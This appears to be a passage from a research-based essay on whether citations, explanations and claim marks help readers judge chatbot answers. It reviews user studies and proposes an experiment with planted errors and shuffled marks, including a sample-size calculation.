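Zhang and colleagues also built a program to calculate the score, which they call *provenance density*. It splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one, and gives every source $s$ a weight $w$ of up to 1 for its reputation and how well its wording matches the claim $c$. It also has the model answer the question five times and finds the share $P$ of pairs of answers that contradict each other. The score is

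$$D = (1 - P)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_c \Big(\sum_s w(s,c)\Big)^{1.2}\right)$$

The $\tanh$ function keeps the score below 1. Despite the name, the formula adds up support without dividing by the number of claims. An answer with three claims, each with three perfectly matching sources, scores about 0.98 if the repeated answers agree. Adding seven claims with no source leaves the score at 0.98. A longer text can also score higher simply because it has more supported claims.

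A good interface can't make up for the score's weakness at picking out false answers. In a test on 200 answers, the probability that the score ranked a sound answer above a false one was about 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. The count of supporting sources alone scored 0.47, partly because the web contains plenty of support for popular misconceptions.

### Explanations and unopened sources

Readers usually have to judge an answer from its explanation and its links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied both by giving 308 US adults eight hard questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked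 not to search the web themselves.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The gap starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

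Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a developer would want from a mark. But people with sources still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

Contradictions within an explanation also helped readers reject wrong answers. Theta wrongly said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. But it suggests a use for marks, since marking the populations and the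 conclusion separately might prompt readers to compare them.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. This raises the question of whether citations reassure people who don't read them.

Links to sources probably raise readers' confidence even when readers don't open them. When Theta was right and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own answer from 4.55 to 5.50 on a seven-point scale, though they opened a source only 28% of the time. Even if everyone who opened one had gone from 4.55 to the maximum of 7, the average would have risen by only about 0.7 points rather than 0.95, so some of the increase almost certainly came from people who saw the links but didn't open them.

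But this reassurance didn't make people accept more of the wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 19.5% of the time without sources, 24.2% with sources they didn't open and 37.0% with sources they opened. People chose whether to open a link, so some of the improvement may be due to more careful people being more likely to open one. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to poor or invented sources could reassure people just as much without helping anyone who opened them.

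In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), 20 students used Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but the students didn't feel a need to check them. When they did check facts, they often used the same sources as Copilot, which can show whether Copilot reported a source correctly but not whether the source is right.

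### Evidence on the same page

People look at evidence far more often when it is close at hand and part of the task. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Each verdict came with the AI's certainty as a percentage and two documents that participants could open without leaving the page. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

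Of these people, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. They followed 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, an acceptance gap of about 38 points.

Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Neither kind significantly changed how often people followed the AI, but explanations reduced how much people read. Among people without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of people with one. Readers may see little reason to open the documents when they already have a clear summary.

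The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. The comparison with the study by Kim and colleagues is also rough, since judging a fact-checker is a different task from answering trivia questions. Still, the difference in how often people opened evidence is large enough that developers should avoid sending readers to another site to check a fact mark. In the Mill Road answer, clicking the mark could show the line from the police report that gives the number 14.

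The documents didn't name their publishers, and some participants tried to judge how reliable each one was from its style. They often treated statistics as a sign of quality. A passage with an exact number may therefore persuade readers who don't know where the number came from.

### Having to give a reason

A developer could also ask readers to do something before they accept an answer, such as writing one sentence on why they believe it. This might make them more selective, because they could cite the police report as a reason to believe the crash count but not as a reason to accept the recommendation.

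None of these experiments compared the same task with and without a written justification, so the idea is still a guess. Before their main online experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. This group opened sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The difference is loosely encouraging, but the first group also had an interviewer present and could ask ChatGPT follow-up questions, either of which could explain it.

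In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, participants had to record after each decision which information they had used. Those who expected this question had a reason to open the evidence. Because everyone had to answer it, we can't tell from the study whether it affected their behavior.

Asking readers to write down their reasons for accepting an answer could also backfire. Someone who has already decided to accept the answer can copy a phrase from its explanation, and may then feel more committed to the answer. A test should therefore compare how often people accept right and wrong answers, since a drop in overall acceptance might only mean that people find writing tiresome.

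### What people question in real conversations

In experiments, researchers tell people to judge an answer, but real users can move on without judging it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examines real users' replies to chatbot answers that contained something checkable. Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of these replies, either by *checking* (asking for support, as in "What is your source?") or by *challenging* (saying that the answer was wrong or offering a correction).

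When an answer contained words of uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was about 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was about 4% higher. Such words are the closest thing to an inference mark in ordinary chatbot answers, and they are evidently associated with only a small change in how users reply. In conversations about technical help, users checked slightly more and challenged less when these words appeared. Users who see that a fix is tentative may be more inclined to ask about it than to argue.

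Users also questioned answers more often when the answers contained web links. Links may be more common on disputed subjects, so this doesn't show that they made users suspicious. The opening topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation predicted users' reactions slightly better than the features of the answer did, though neither group of factors predicted them well.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, users questioned at least 70% of the answers they replied to. An average can therefore hide differences between two groups, and marks might help people who already question answers but do little for everyone else.

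The conversation records don't show whether anyone opened a link or searched elsewhere, so someone who checked the crash count on the police website without saying so would count as accepting the answer. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, looking up more information online was among the most common ways to check an answer. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom.

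### Choosing a display

No experiment has compared all the ways to show the three marks, but the studies of related displays give some idea of what to expect:

| Display | In the Mill Road answer | Likely strength | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the sentence | "Judging by other towns, a lower limit would prevent about one crash a year" | Says where the claim comes from, and survives copying | Adds length, and readers may miss it |
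| Colour | The estimate has a pale background | Readers can scan it quickly | Means nothing without a key, and disappears in plain text |
| Symbols | A small icon after the estimate | Takes little space | A tick looks like a promise that the claim is true |
| Details on demand | Clicking the mark opens the assumption about drivers | Keeps the answer short | Does nothing for people who never click |

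In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, source icons combined with a sentence about agreement rated highest for giving people enough information to judge an answer. A bubble was more noticeable than a plain label but made a worse impression. Interviewees preferred details that opened inside the answer over pop-ups, and they liked seeing the exact passage from a source. One suggested bolding doubtful parts, with a request to fact-check them.

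Which claims are coloured may matter more than the colour itself. Highlighting facts led students in the study by Nguyen and colleagues to accept more errors. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson that highlighted the uncertain parts of an answer instead. People relied less on wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Colour may simply make readers more or less accepting, depending on whether they take it as a sign that a claim is reliable or doubtful.

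A developer could sensibly start by putting a short, clickable word after each claim. A fact mark would open the supporting passage, an inference mark would open the assumption behind the claim, and a value mark would open the standard it relies on. If the developer uses colour, it is better to colour inferences than facts, because readers most need to question inferences. That would need testing, since a page full of coloured inferences could make people distrust sound reasoning.

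### The missing experiment

Researchers could find out whether the three marks help by giving people the same answers in three forms:

- no marks
- correct marks, agreed in advance by people using the rulebook
- shuffled marks, with the same number of each mark but randomly reassigned to claims within the answer

The shuffled version looks just like the correct one, so if correct marks help more, the information in them must be the reason. The difference between shuffled marks and no marks shows the effect of merely having marks, which may clutter the page or make the model seem careful.

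Some shuffled marks will still be right. If 60% of claims are facts, 30% inferences and 10% value judgments, a shuffled mark matches the correct one about 46% of the time, which is also the chance agreement between two labellers. The group that sees shuffled marks would therefore show how readers respond when a model marks claims badly.

Each participant could read eight short answers about local decisions, with the source documents one click away. Four of the answers would each contain one planted error. Some errors would be in reported facts, such as giving 41 crashes when the police report lists 14. Others would be in the reasoning, such as assuming that drivers will obey a new speed limit when the documents show that they ignored the last one.

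The first is error detection, in which participants select the claim they think is wrong or say that there isn't one. The researchers should count false alarms as well as errors found, because a person who distrusts everything will find plenty of errors. They should report timeouts separately, and separate the results for facts from those for inferences in case marks help with one and hurt with the other.

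The second is separating evidence from recommendation. After participants read an answer, researchers could ask them whether a councillor who accepts every number in it but opposes the lower limit has made a mistake. People who see that the recommendation also depends on how much a minute's delay matters should say no. The marks must be hidden before the question appears, or people could copy the labels without understanding them. Having everyone read the same final answer without marks would show whether they had learned to make the distinction themselves.

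The researchers should also record whether participants noticed the marks, how much they trusted each answer and which documents they opened. Afterwards, the researchers would need to tell participants about the planted errors and shuffled marks.

The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. The difference of 0.13 standard deviations in trust between confidence labels and percentages is a reasonable guide to how small such effects can be. To detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

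$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. Here 1.96 is the cut-off for the test and 0.84 comes from the 80% power, which means that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With $d = 0.13$, the result is $15.7/0.0169$, or about 930 people per group and 2,790 in all. If half the people without marks find an error, a difference of this size would raise the share to about 56.5%.

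If the researchers compare all three pairs of groups and use a stricter significance threshold to account for the multiple comparisons, they need about 1,240 people per group. If each person instead judges eight answers, with a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, about 280 per group would be enough at the original 5% level. But people who see eight sets of shuffled marks may learn to ignore them, so the researchers should also analyze the first answers separately, which still requires 930 people per group.

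The effect might be much larger. In the highlighting study, error detection fell by about 0.66 standard deviations, and an experiment could detect an effect of that size with fewer than 40 people per group. Planning for an effect that large would be risky, because small studies tend to find an effect only when chance exaggerates it.

The same experiment could test whether written justifications help on average by asking a random half of each group to write a sentence before deciding. Testing whether writing makes the marks more useful would take about four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size.
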